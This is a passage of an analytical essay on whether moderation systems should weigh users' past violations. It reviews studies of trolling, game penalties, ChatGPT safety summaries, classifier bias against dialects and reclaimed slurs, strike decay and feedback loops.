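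The prompt from Meta described earlier includes an account's recent content, but Liu and colleagues don't use it to show that this improves decisions. Other systems have moved away from using information about the sender. Chance and Chang (2026) observe in *Policy Over Purpose* that earlier classifiers often used information such as the speaker's identity, whereas current ones mostly apply a written policy to the text.

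Slurs are a good test of that approach because some members of the groups they target use them with pride or affection. Chance and Chang gave eight language-model systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. People from the relevant communities had labelled the posts, and no system reliably matched their labels. Explaining in the prompt how reclaimed and hostile uses differ changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

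This suggests that clearer rules won't be enough, and that a moderator who knew the speaker might well do better. The study doesn't show that, however, because the annotators labelled each post assuming its author belonged to the group, and the models judged single posts, not authors' histories. The general-purpose models in the audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also much less capable than current ones.

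Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used information about tweet authors, but only their profile biographies. They worked with 1,086 Italian and 876 Spanish tweets containing terms for LGBTQ+ people. They first used a language model to predict from each tweet and biography whether the author was part of the community or close to it. They then trained a model of the author on these predictions and combined it with a model of the tweet. Macro F1 changed from 0.90 to 0.88 in Italian and from 0.67 to 0.64 in Spanish, and neither difference was statistically significant.

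The simpler classifier in the comparison read the biography too, so biographies may still be useful, but building a separate model of the author didn't help. A platform that modelled authors this way would also have to guess at something close to its users' sexual orientation, which is hard to justify under Article 9 of the GDPR without a clear benefit.

This evidence does not show whether a current language model would moderate better if given a month of someone's messages. A platform could test this fairly easily by having the model judge messages sent after a certain date, with only what each sender had written before that date as history. Reviewers who had read the full conversation would supply the correct answers. The platform could then run the comparison described earlier for insults, adding a little more of the sender's past each time.

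### ChatGPT's safety summaries

The largest reported gains come from a different task. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a feature that carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. Like Roblox's Sentinel, it looks for danger that a single message may not reveal. Someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that they want to hurt a colleague, then open a new conversation on Thursday and ask when an office building is usually empty. Without Monday's conversation, the question looks harmless.

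In a feature OpenAI calls safety summaries, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously, for instance by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting a safer alternative. The feature covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts advised on when to write a summary, how much of the past to include and how long to consider it.

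Unlike a strike count, a summary keeps some of the meaning of what a person wrote, and it can be much shorter than the conversation. It isn't meant as a general memory for personalising replies. A note that somebody has talked about suicide is about as sensitive as a stored message can be, so the short storage period and narrow use are important.

OpenAI tested the system on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

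| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| In a separate conversation | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The figures for separate conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The improvements within a single conversation show that some of the benefit doesn't require keeping any information after the conversation ends.

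These are big improvements, but OpenAI hasn't published the rates it started from. If 52% is a relative increase, safe responses might have gone from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. If it is an increase in percentage points, they might have gone from 40% to 92%. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully and didn't report a separate result for the summaries, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

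In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The lower score is a concern because ChatGPT may treat an error in a summary as a fact about the user. It could mean that most summaries had trivial slips, or that most were perfect and a few were badly wrong. In the most extreme case, if every summary scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. OpenAI doesn't publish the distribution or say who gave the scores.

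Suppose a novelist asks how a character might poison her husband, and the summary records an interest in poisoning a husband but leaves out the novel. A week later she asks which garden chemicals are dangerous to keep in the house, and ChatGPT gives an evasive answer. She has no reason to connect the two conversations, so she may not realise there is anything to correct.

OpenAI checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but an average over everyday chats could easily hide a rare mistake like the novelist's. The false-positive rate is missing. Suppose one user in 10,000 is at serious risk, and the system writes a worrying summary for all of those users and for one in 1,000 of the others. About ten people would then have a mistaken summary for each person who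 needed one. Many people would accept that ratio for suicide risk if a mistaken summary only led to a gentler reply, but fewer would if ChatGPT also refused to answer ordinary questions.

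## Whether past misconduct predicts future misconduct

A past violation helps to predict the next one if the same users break the rules month after month, but it is almost useless if most abuse comes from ordinary people who lose their temper once. Two studies of comments on news sites, which share three authors, seem to support opposite conclusions about which is true.

### Ten posts and a later ban

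Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, analysed nearly 40 million comments posted by 1.7 million users over 18 months on CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN. They selected 11,872 users whom moderators eventually banned permanently, excluding link spammers and anyone with fewer than five posts, and matched them with equally active users who were never banned.

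A program used each person's first ten posts to predict whether they would later be banned. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.82, and still 0.80 with only the first five posts. Many of those later banned evidently behaved differently from the start. On CNN, moderators' early deletions predicted bans better (0.75) than writing style did (0.62), so even a very short conduct record was informative.

Half the users in this test were future offenders, whereas moderators on the CNN site banned about one user in 30. The program's overall accuracy was 74%. If it were right about 74% of future offenders and 74% of other users, only about nine in every 100 people it flagged on the site would later be banned. That might justify reading their posts sooner, but certainly not punishing them in advance.

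Given five consecutive posts by a banned user, the program also did better the closer those posts were to the ban. CNN's banned users lasted only 42 days on average, so the study measured persistence over weeks and can't show whether a strike from last year still matters.

About half the banned users had posts deleted throughout their time on the site. Moderators deleted more than half of what each of them wrote, and the program identified 99% of them. It identified only 41% of the other banned users, whose deletion rates were much like everyone else's until the second half of their time there.

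Some of that late rise occurred because the users' posts got worse. Crowd-workers rated the appropriateness of CNN posts from 1 to 5, and the average for banned users fell from 3.0 near the start of their time there to 2.3 near the end, while the average for other users fell from 3.5 to 3.2. But moderators also became more likely to delete a banned user's late post than an early one of similar quality, so a user's growing record was partly a result of stricter moderation.

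### A bad mood and a bad thread

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested whether circumstances could lead ordinary people to troll, which they defined broadly to include swearing, personal attacks and irrelevant posts. They paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then join an online discussion. Some got an easy quiz, while others got one too hard to finish in time. Most of those given the hard quiz learnt they had scored well below average, which put them in a worse mood. Everyone then read an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton and had to post at least one comment. The first three comments already on the page were either mild or insulting.

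Two experts judged the 791 resulting posts without knowing which version each person had seen. The table gives the share they considered trolling.

| | Mild comments first | Insulting comments first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The researchers decided who saw which version, so differences in character are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The rates are much higher than on a real news site, perhaps because the experts counted sarcasm and off-topic remarks and because people had to post even when they had nothing to say.

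The same researchers then examined 16.5 million comments on CNN, of which readers had flagged 3.5%. About 26% of the flagged comments came from people with no flags in earlier discussions. Cheng and colleagues infer from this that ordinary users do a lot of the trolling. The other 74% or so came from people who had been flagged before, although someone who comments every day will eventually be flagged.

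To compare the explanations, they trained a model to predict whether readers would flag a comment, using 116,026 comments, half of them flagged.

| Information the model used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| The user's recent history | 0.60 |
| The user's overall history of flags | 0.66 |
| The preceding comments in the discussion | 0.74 |
| The preceding comments and the recent history | 0.77 |
| Everything available | 0.78 |

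"Anyone Can Become a Troll" concludes that mood and context together explain trolling better than a person's history does. However, nobody measured the mood of CNN's readers, so the model instead used the time and day, how long ago the user had last posted, and whether readers had flagged the user's last comment in a different discussion. That flag is a very short conduct record. The result is therefore a good argument for using a short record rather than a long one, but a much weaker argument for using no record.

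A flagged comment predicts another, but less strongly as time passes. Among users with previously clean records, those who had a comment flagged by readers had a 4.6% chance of a flag on their next comment in another discussion, compared with 2.1% for similar users without a flag. The risk was highest if the person posted again within five minutes, and had begun to fall after ten. This may be because bad moods pass, but people who control their tempers better may also wait longer before posting.

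### How both can be true

The 2015 study predicted whether moderators would ever ban a person, while the 2017 study mostly predicted whether readers would flag one comment. Someone who is much more likely than average to be banned can still write mostly harmless comments. Even for the users in the last comparison, whose risk had doubled, the chance that their next comment would be flagged was below 5%.

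The studies also looked at different people. The 2017 study was about the general population, so its analysis of CNN left out banned users and anyone whose posts had all been deleted by moderators. Their records would probably have been the most useful. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users whose posts were constantly deleted may have been trolls by nature, and that those whose deletions began late may have got into a heated discussion. This fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

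The surrounding discussion can much more than double the risk. When none of the first four comments in a CNN sub-discussion were flagged, the fifth comment, if a newcomer wrote it, had a 2% chance of being flagged. When all four were flagged, the chance was 49%. Some of that difference must come from the subject, since an inflammatory topic provokes everybody, but a moderator trying to predict the next comment should still look at the thread before looking up the author.

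### The worst one per cent

Staff at Riot Games, the maker of the team game *League of Legends*, once coded the chat from thousands of matches a day. They found that about 1% of players were consistently toxic and that these players produced only about 5% of the toxicity, according to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* Jeffrey Lin, who led the research, attributed most of the rest to "the average person just having a bad day".

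If 1% of players cause 5% of the abuse, each of them causes about five times as much as an average player. That is a useful signal, but banning all of them would leave 95% of the abuse in place. PCGamesN gives the same two percentages for "reported negative experiences", so at least one version of the figure depends on what players chose to report.

Riot's other figures look similar but measure different things. Lin also said that 87% of online toxicity came from neutral and positive people having an occasional bad day (quoted in GamesIndustry.biz). In an update from about 2022, Riot Games writes that 95% of *people* who are disruptive in games are only disruptive sometimes. In a 2025 post that appears in Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System* (2025), Matthew Leung-Harrison, one of Riot's lead designers, said that 95% of disruptive *incidents* come from otherwise neutral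 or positive players.

A small share of disruptive players can cause most of the incidents. If 95 of 100 disruptive players offend once a year and the other five offend fifty times each, those five account for 250 of the 345 incidents, or 72%. The 2022 figure is therefore compatible with habitual offenders causing most of the abuse. The 2025 figure isn't, but Riot has not explained how it decides that a player is "otherwise neutral".

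Leung-Harrison's post explains why players who rarely misbehave can still make a game unpleasant. If each of a player's four teammates has a 1% chance of lashing out in a match, the player has about a 50% chance of seeing an outburst within 17 matches. A different teammate will usually be responsible each time, so a record of who lashed out before won't help much.

### What the report data can show

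In its early years, *League of Legends* had a system called the Tribunal, in which volunteer players voted on whether to punish other players. For *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) collected 1.46 million Tribunal cases from North America, western Europe and South Korea, with 10.9 million reports from 6 million matches. A player came before the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports. The voters punished about 84% of the accused and pardoned the rest.

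The data can't show that these players were habitual offenders, though many probably were. The cases were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't see how anyone behaved before or after their case. Someone who has played thousands of matches is also more likely to have hundreds of reports. And 16% of the accused were pardoned despite the reports against them, partly because players report teammates for simply playing badly.

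In *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) trained a program to predict voters' verdicts on players reported for toxic behaviour. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 when it used only the reports, and 0.80 when it also used the chat and the players' performance. The verdicts concerned the same matches as the reports, so these results aren't evidence that reports predict future behaviour. The voters could also see the reports, which may have influenced their verdicts.

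Even heavily reported players seem to respond to what happens in the match. In *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game*, Kwak and Blackburn (2014) compared the chat of accused players with that of opponents who had not reported them. Early in a match, both groups discussed strategy. Later, the accused stopped praising and coordinating with their teammates and turned to insults. Of 252 two-word phrases typical of accused players, 209 were most common late in the match, when a team often realises that it is losing. A filter that monitors the current match, as Ubisoft's ToxBuster does, could detect this change without data on the player's past.

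### Choosing whom to monitor in *Call of Duty*

Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, directly compared context with past offences as predictors of abusive speech. Analysing everyone's voice chat is expensive, so a company may want to choose which players to monitor before each match. The researchers used a month of data from *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, covering 8.8 million players and 207 million observations, each of one player in one match. An automated system had flagged abusive speech in about one observation in 2,700.

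Their program estimates the chance that a player will be abusive from eight facts:

- the player's skill, and the average skill gap with opponents and with teammates (three facts)
- whether any teammates belong to the player's own party, meaning people who chose to play together, and what share of the team they make up (two facts)
- how many matches the player has played in the current session
- how many reports others have filed against the player in the last 24 hours
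- how many reports the player has filed in the last 24 hours

The program monitors the player if

estimated probability + δ × standard error > c

where c is the cost of monitoring and δ sets how much the company values learning about uncertain cases. Suppose c is 0.1%, the estimate is 0.05%, its standard error is 0.03% and δ is 2. The left side is 0.11%, so the program monitors the player even though abuse seems unlikely, and uses the result to improve its estimates the next day.

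The researchers compared this with monitoring a random share of players and continuing to monitor anyone caught once. The table also shows what random choice alone would achieve on average.

| Share of observations monitored | Abuse found: random choice | Abuse found: past offenders | Abuse found: eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 30% | 30% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 85% |

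Morrier and colleagues say these results challenge the view that toxicity is a fixed trait of a few individuals. The results show that using context can find more abuse than relying on a simple list of past offenders. But at the lowest level of monitoring, following past offenders found more than twice as much abuse as choosing at random, so past behaviour clearly helped predict abuse too.

The program with eight facts also used a conduct record, the number of reports against a player in the last 24 hours. With the other facts held equal, each report multiplied the odds of abuse by about 1.3. Having a teammate from the same party multiplied the odds by nearly five, perhaps because people talk more among friends. Skill and a habit of playing with friends don't change much from one match to the next, so some of this "context" describes the player more than the situation.

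The list of past offenders was a crude baseline, because it treated one offence the same as twenty and offences never expired. The researchers recommend adding past moderation decisions to their program in future work. Until somebody does, we don't know whether a year of strikes would improve on predictions based on a day of reports.

### How games use their records

Microsoft introduced a strike system for Xbox in 2023. Suspensions get longer as strikes accumulate, and a player with eight strikes loses multiplayer and chat for a year. Each strike expires after six months. In *Dota 2*, a team game made by Valve, each player has a behaviour score that falls when others report them and recovers as they play without trouble. Low-scoring players tend to be matched with one another and can lose access to chat. Valve's *Counter-Strike* chooses opponents and teammates using a hidden Trust Factor,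 which is based on factors such as how long someone has played and how often others have reported them for cheating. *League of Legends* has honour levels, which rise when teammates commend a player and fall after a penalty.

All four systems mainly affect whom people play with, what they can use or what rewards they get. Evidence that these systems reduce abuse would therefore not show that a sender's record helps a classifier judge an individual message.

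Good evidence of either effect is scarce. An earlier version of *Dota 2* automatically muted players who received enough reports. Valve said that abuse fell significantly, but Blackburn and Kwak note that players disagreed, and that some were using reports to harass innocent people. Raw reports are a poor record of misconduct even when nobody reports maliciously. Riot Games says that of 120 million games with at least one report about communication, 13 million (about 11%) led to a finding of misconduct.

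Riot also tried barring badly behaved players from ranked matches, its most competitive mode, until they improved. Highly negative ranked games then fell by 47%, to 0.8% of the total, according to Rock Paper Shotgun. The threat may have made people behave better, but removing the barred players would have made ranked matches more civil even if their behaviour had not changed.

### Reform after a penalty

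Riot has more detailed evidence on individual players. At first, many didn't know why they had been banned, so the company began to explain. When it told them only what kind of behaviour had led to the ban, 50% avoided further punishable behaviour for three months. When it sent "reform cards" with the Tribunal's judgement and the offending chat, 70% did. Once an automated system gave feedback within minutes, the figure rose to 92% (Scientific American).

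Prompt, specific feedback probably helps, but these weren't controlled experiments like those Riot ran on other questions. Cummings (2013) reports in *GDC*, a summary of a talk by Lin, that all banned players received the cards, so there was no comparison group. The automated system may also have caught milder offenders than the Tribunal, which saw only people with hundreds of reports.

Riot has since reported that fewer than 10% of the players it penalised in 2021 received another penalty that year, and concluded that "penalties work". Some surely do, but chance could produce a similar figure. A player with a constant one in 1,000 chance of an outburst in any match might be penalised for one. Even if the penalty had no effect, the player would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of getting through the next 100 matches without another outburst.

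Players who received a penalty in December were also followed for only a short time, and a player with a permanent ban can't get another penalty on the same account. More importantly, Riot doesn't say how many players *without* a penalty went on to receive one. If it was 2%, a player with a penalty would be up to five times as likely to offend, and the record would be informative even though few players reoffend.

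Harsher treatment does not necessarily help. Leung-Harrison says that more severe penalties haven't meaningfully changed the rate of offences in *League of Legends*. In the 2015 study of news sites, Cheng and colleagues compared users whose first five posts were of similar quality. Users who had at least four of the five deleted by moderators wrote worse posts afterwards than those who had one or none deleted. The program that measured quality was not very accurate, though, so the moderators may have noticed real differences that it missed.

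A ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the banned player's behaviour. In 2026 Riot Games began suspending players from the game for hate speech, threats and severe aggression. Previously it had only restricted their chat. According to Riot's */dev* post on the change, players felt it was wrong to see people who had "said awful things" join another match immediately. Riot's aim was partly to keep those people away from other players.

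### Coming back under another name

A record is tied to an account, and the account's owner can often get another one. Leung-Harrison says that banned players switch to spare accounts, buy new ones or take over those of friends who have stopped playing. He estimates that about 0.1% of people repeatedly behave egregiously, and says that many of them continue until they are permanently banned. The players with the most informative records therefore have the most reason to switch accounts.

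Riot now applies a penalty to all the accounts it can link to the same person. At a briefing in Seoul in July 2026, the company said that each penalty led it to suspend an average of 1.3 additional accounts, according to Inven Global's *'LoL' Autofill Matchmaking Hits 91%, Dodge Rate Drops to 3%* (2026). This suggests that a record kept separately for each account would miss a good deal of a person's past behaviour, though the average doesn't show how much the number of additional accounts varied between people.

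The system works especially well in South Korea, where the law requires people to prove their real names before opening an account. Elsewhere, a company would have to collect identity documents or track devices to get the same result, and identity documents can be stolen, as Discord users' identity photos were. Treating every new account with suspicion would avoid the need for either, but it would disadvantage all the harmless newcomers.

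A service may not need to know who a returning troublemaker is. If ten posts are enough to detect many future offenders, someone who behaves the same way under a new name will soon look suspicious again. Other users will still see a few bad posts each time, which is tolerable for insults but not for threats or grooming.

### How quickly a strike should fade

If recent behaviour predicts better than old behaviour, a service should give old strikes less weight. It could do this with a half-life, the time a strike takes to lose half its weight. With a half-life of 90 days, the weight after *t* days is

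weight = 0.5^(t / 90)

With a 90-day half-life, a year-old strike has gone through about 4.06 half-lives (365 / 90) and keeps about 6% of its original weight (0.5^4.06 ≈ 0.06). The table compares this with a strike that counts fully for a year and then disappears.

| Age of the strike | Weight with a 90-day half-life | Weight with a one-year expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 79% | 100% |
| 90 days | 50% | 100% |
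| 180 days | 25% | 100% |
| 364 days | 6% | 100% |
| 366 days | 6% | 0% |

A fixed expiry date is easier to explain, but it changes a user's standing abruptly even though nothing else about the user has changed. Gradual decay avoids this and makes the total a measure of how often someone offends. A person who gets a strike every 30 days will eventually have a score of about 4.8 just after each strike. The score is 2 for a strike every 90 days and 1.06 for one a year, barely more than for a first offence. A service that acted only on scores above 3 would therefore not act against occasional offenders, however many years they had used it.

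The service can calculate the score without a full history by storing only the current score and the date of the last update. When a new strike arrives, it multiplies the old score by 0.5^(days since the last strike / 90) and adds 1. But if a user wins an appeal, the service needs the date of the mistaken strike to subtract the right amount, so it should keep each strike's date until the time for appeals has passed.

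Decay reduces a strike's influence but doesn't delete the record. A strike that keeps 0.4% of its weight after two years has no practical effect on the score, so a service would struggle to justify still storing it under the GDPR. Serious offences may need a longer half-life because a mistake in the user's favour could do much more harm. Meta's four-year limit for severe violations is an example of this longer timescale.

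Reducing a strike's weight over time also fails to account for time away from the service. After a year, a strike keeps 6% of its weight whether the person left or sent 5,000 harmless messages, though only the messages are evidence of improvement. A game could instead reduce the weight with each match played, but players could then work off a strike by rushing through easy matches.

None of the studies here supports a half-life of 90 days in particular. After a flagged comment on CNN, the risk of another began to fall within minutes, while habitual offenders on the same site kept misbehaving for weeks. A service could test half-lives of a day, a week, 90 days and a year on its own past data, and choose the shortest that predicts nearly as well as the others.

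## Whether records entrench unfair treatment

A strike with a half-life fades at the same speed whether or not the user deserved it. If a classifier wrongly flags some people more often than others, their records fill up faster. A service that treats a bad record as grounds for suspicion will then flag them even more often, creating a feedback loop.

### How one mistake leads to another

Two users each send 1,000 messages, of which 10 break a rule. The classifier catches 80% of the violations, so eight go on each user's record. It also wrongly flags 1% of the first user's 990 harmless messages and 2% of the second user's, perhaps because the second user writes in a dialect it handles badly. The second user ends up with a worse record despite behaving the same way. The service responds by lowering the flagging threshold for that user, which raises their false-positive rate to 3%.

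| | Real violations recorded | Harmless messages recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, every thousand messages | 8 | 9.9 | 17.9 |
| Second user, first thousand | 8 | 19.8 | 27.8 |
| Second user, next thousand | 8 | 29.7 | 37.7 |

In the next thousand messages, the second user collects on average more than twice as many recorded violations as the first. The lower threshold might also catch real violations that the service used to miss, but the second user sends only two of those per thousand. If the service checked its policy against its own records, the policy would seem to work, because the user it had marked as risky went on to collect more violations.

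Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how strongly the service reacts. Here, an excess of 9.9 entries over the first user's total raised the false-positive rate by one percentage point, and each extra point produces another 9.9 entries. If the service reacts this strongly after every thousand messages, the rate goes from 2% to 3%, 4% and 5%, and keeps rising. If it reacts half as strongly, the rate goes from 2% to 2.5% and 2.75%, and levels off at 3%, but the second user still ends up with twice as many entries as the first.

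The example assumes that classifiers make more mistakes about some groups, that these mistakes end up in people's records, and that a bad record leads to further mistakes. Researchers have plenty of evidence about classifiers' errors, but much less about what happens to a person's record afterwards.

### Dialects

The best-known early findings date from 2019. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. The people who labelled the tweets were part of the problem, since they called fewer tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often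 in tweets written in African American English.

More recent tests still find the problem, although it varies a lot between programs. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. But an average score doesn't show how many harmless messages a service would flag, and the messages in the two dialects may also have been about different things.

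In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) dealt with the second difficulty by having a language model rewrite the same image-generation prompts in five dialects. Of these prompts, 2,400 were harmless. A filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. One prompt described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed. Its toxicity score was 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, enough to change its classification from safe to toxic.

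Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the filter's response. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, and the typos did not have the same effect.

But NSFW-T treated Indian English almost the same as standard English, and it flagged only 8% of the harmless prompts in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation program detected 30% of the toxic prompts in standard English, compared with about 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English. A service using that program would tend to record too few of the toxic messages that dialect speakers send. The tests used image prompts rewritten by a machine, so the exact rates may not carry over to chat, but they show that a service can't assume which way its own classifier errs.

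### Reclaimed slurs

Classifiers also make mistakes about slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. In the audit described earlier, Chance and Chang found that WildGuard, a moderation system designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed sense. It also flagged nearly all the hateful posts, so it barely distinguished between the two. They measured each system's agreement with people from the relevant communities using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero.

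A user who greets friends with a reclaimed slur every day could therefore collect many mistaken strikes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which audited five commercial moderation programs with more than five million queries, also found that they over-moderated reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, two toxicity classifiers rated different communities' slang as the most toxic, but both gave some of their highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs.

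*Lost in Moderation* also reports that the commercial programs often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. That would affect far more people than the problem with slurs, because nearly everyone sometimes mentions a group they belong to. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides evidence that newer language models have mostly stopped doing this. The study gave four models sentences that were identical except for the group named. In the full test, which also included other sentences, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Among the matched sentences alone, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups.

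This is reassuring for people who write "I'm a Black teacher", but not for people who use reclaimed slurs. It also leaves the question about dialects open, because Wang and Song changed who the sentence was about, not how its author wrote.

In tests of hate speech detection, one model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. If a service kept records based on that model, people who abuse women would look better behaved than people who abuse other groups just as often.

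### Removals and malicious reports

Unequal errors affect a sender's record only if they lead to removals or strikes. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 social media users about content and accounts that platforms had removed. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than others.

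The groups lost posts for different reasons. Conservatives were more likely to have lost posts that were offensive or allegedly offensive, or that contained misinformation or hate speech, and the researchers concluded that many of these posts broke the rules. Transgender participants often said that platforms had removed their posts as "adult" even though the posts followed the guidelines. Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice. The survey relied on people's own accounts, so the researchers couldn't check every post against the rules. Even so, the findings suggest that comparing removal rates isn't enough to prove whether groups are treated fairly.

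A strike count does not record the reason for each strike. Three strikes for posting false medical advice count the same as three for photographs of gender-related surgery that a classifier mistook for pornography, even if the platform explicitly allows such photographs.

Other users can also deliberately damage a person's record. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, note that disgruntled users can coordinate their reports to overwhelm moderators and target people with opposing views. Haimson and colleagues cite research on transgender people who lost their Tinder accounts after other users reported them as fake.

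Raw report counts are the easiest records to manipulate. In the *Call of Duty* study, each report in the past 24 hours multiplied a player's estimated odds of abusive speech by about 1.3. If that relationship held for larger numbers, ten friends who each reported an innocent player once would multiply that player's estimated odds by nearly 14, from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 200. The program would only have monitored the player's speech, so the player might never have noticed. A game that automatically muted players after enough reports would do much more harm.

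Counting only the reports that moderators uphold is safer, but a group can still damage someone's record. Suppose a group reports 200 harmless messages by one person, and moderators wrongly uphold 2% of such reports. That person gets four undeserved strikes, while an equally harmless person whom nobody targeted gets none. The service can treat repeated reports about one message as a single case, but a determined group will spread its reports over many messages.

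### When a bad record attracts attention

In the 2015 study of news sites, moderators became stricter with the users they eventually banned, and having most of their early posts deleted may have made some users behave worse. Harsh treatment may therefore cause some of the misconduct that later seems to justify it.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models mathematically how such a loop can run away. In the model, a police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the force draws a ball from an urn, red for A or black for B, to choose where to send the officer, then puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody discovers crimes in the other area.

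If the two areas have equal crime rates, the force never learns this. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of visits is equally likely, from almost all in A to almost all in B. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the officer will eventually spend almost all their time in B. A fair division would give B only 52% of the visits (11/21).

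In one simulation based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, the area with more drug use should have received about 57% of the policing, but its share rose towards 100%. This happened even though each past record in the model had a 1% chance of being removed after every round, so letting old strikes against a sender expire may not be enough to stop a feedback loop.

Reports from residents help because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the model's formula gives B about 54% of the visits in the same example, close to its fair share. User reports could help in the same way on a platform, but not if some groups attract more malicious reports.

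Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes discovered in heavily policed areas. If the officer visits A on 90% of days and B on the other 10%, the force should ignore 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. In simulations, this brought the division of policing close to the true crime rates. A platform could make a similar adjustment by dividing each user's violations by the share of their messages it had reviewed. If it found ten violations by reviewing half of one user's messages, and one by reviewing 5% of another's, it would estimate a total of 20 for each.

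This model fits moderation less well than policing. A classifier usually scores everyone's messages, so people with clean records are still observed, unlike neighbourhoods that police don't visit. The model fits better where checking takes a lot of resources, as with voice chat or human review. In the *Call of Duty* study, for example, players on the simple list of past offenders stayed under monitoring after being caught once, but an abusive player whom the random draw never selected couldn't get onto the list.

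The model also assumes that the officer records only real crimes, whereas the two users at the start of this section differed only in how many mistakes the classifier made about them. Dividing by the share of messages reviewed would not help the second user, because the service had already checked all 1,000 messages from both. However, unlike the police, a platform can have somebody judge the same message again without knowing who sent it.

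### People with no record

A service knows nothing about a newcomer's conduct, so it must either suspect every newcomer or let banned users start afresh, a dilemma de Laat raised about reputation scores. The first few false flags also matter more to newcomers than to anyone else. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a newcomer has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag in the first 50 harmless messages. At 2%, the chance is 64%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues summarise research showing that newcomers are less likely to stay after moderators undo their work, especially if nobody explains why. Those who leave never build the good record that would have protected them. A study of long-standing users will therefore tend to underestimate the unfairness, because some of the people most affected have left.

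A service can at least avoid reading too much into a short record by mixing it with the average. If the average user breaks a rule in one message out of 500, the service can calculate

estimated rate = (strikes + 1) / (messages + 500)

This formula treats everyone as though they had already sent 500 messages and received one strike. In the earlier example, a new user with ten messages and one mistaken strike had a measured rate of 10%, which gave a 69% chance that an ambiguous new message broke a rule. The formula lowers the estimated rate to 2/510, or 0.4%, and the chance to about 7%. For somebody with one strike in 5,000 messages, the estimated rate is 0.04%.

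The formula is also slow to identify a newcomer who really is abusive. Five violations in ten messages give an estimated rate of only 1.2%. A service could choose a number smaller than 500, but the first few strikes, including mistaken ones, would then count for more.

### Algorithmic flags on 23 Wikipedias

Human moderators also treat people differently based on who those people seem to be, and a program that draws moderators' attention to the content might make them fairer. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied one such tool, RCFilters, on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. RCFilters adds coloured flags to the list of recent edits, based on a score from another program, ORES, which estimates the probability that an edit is damaging.

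The list also shows whether an editor has an account and whether a registered editor has a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create a user page early on, so not having one suggests inexperience. Patrollers can treat the lack of an account or user page as a reason for suspicion, though neither is a record of the editor's conduct.

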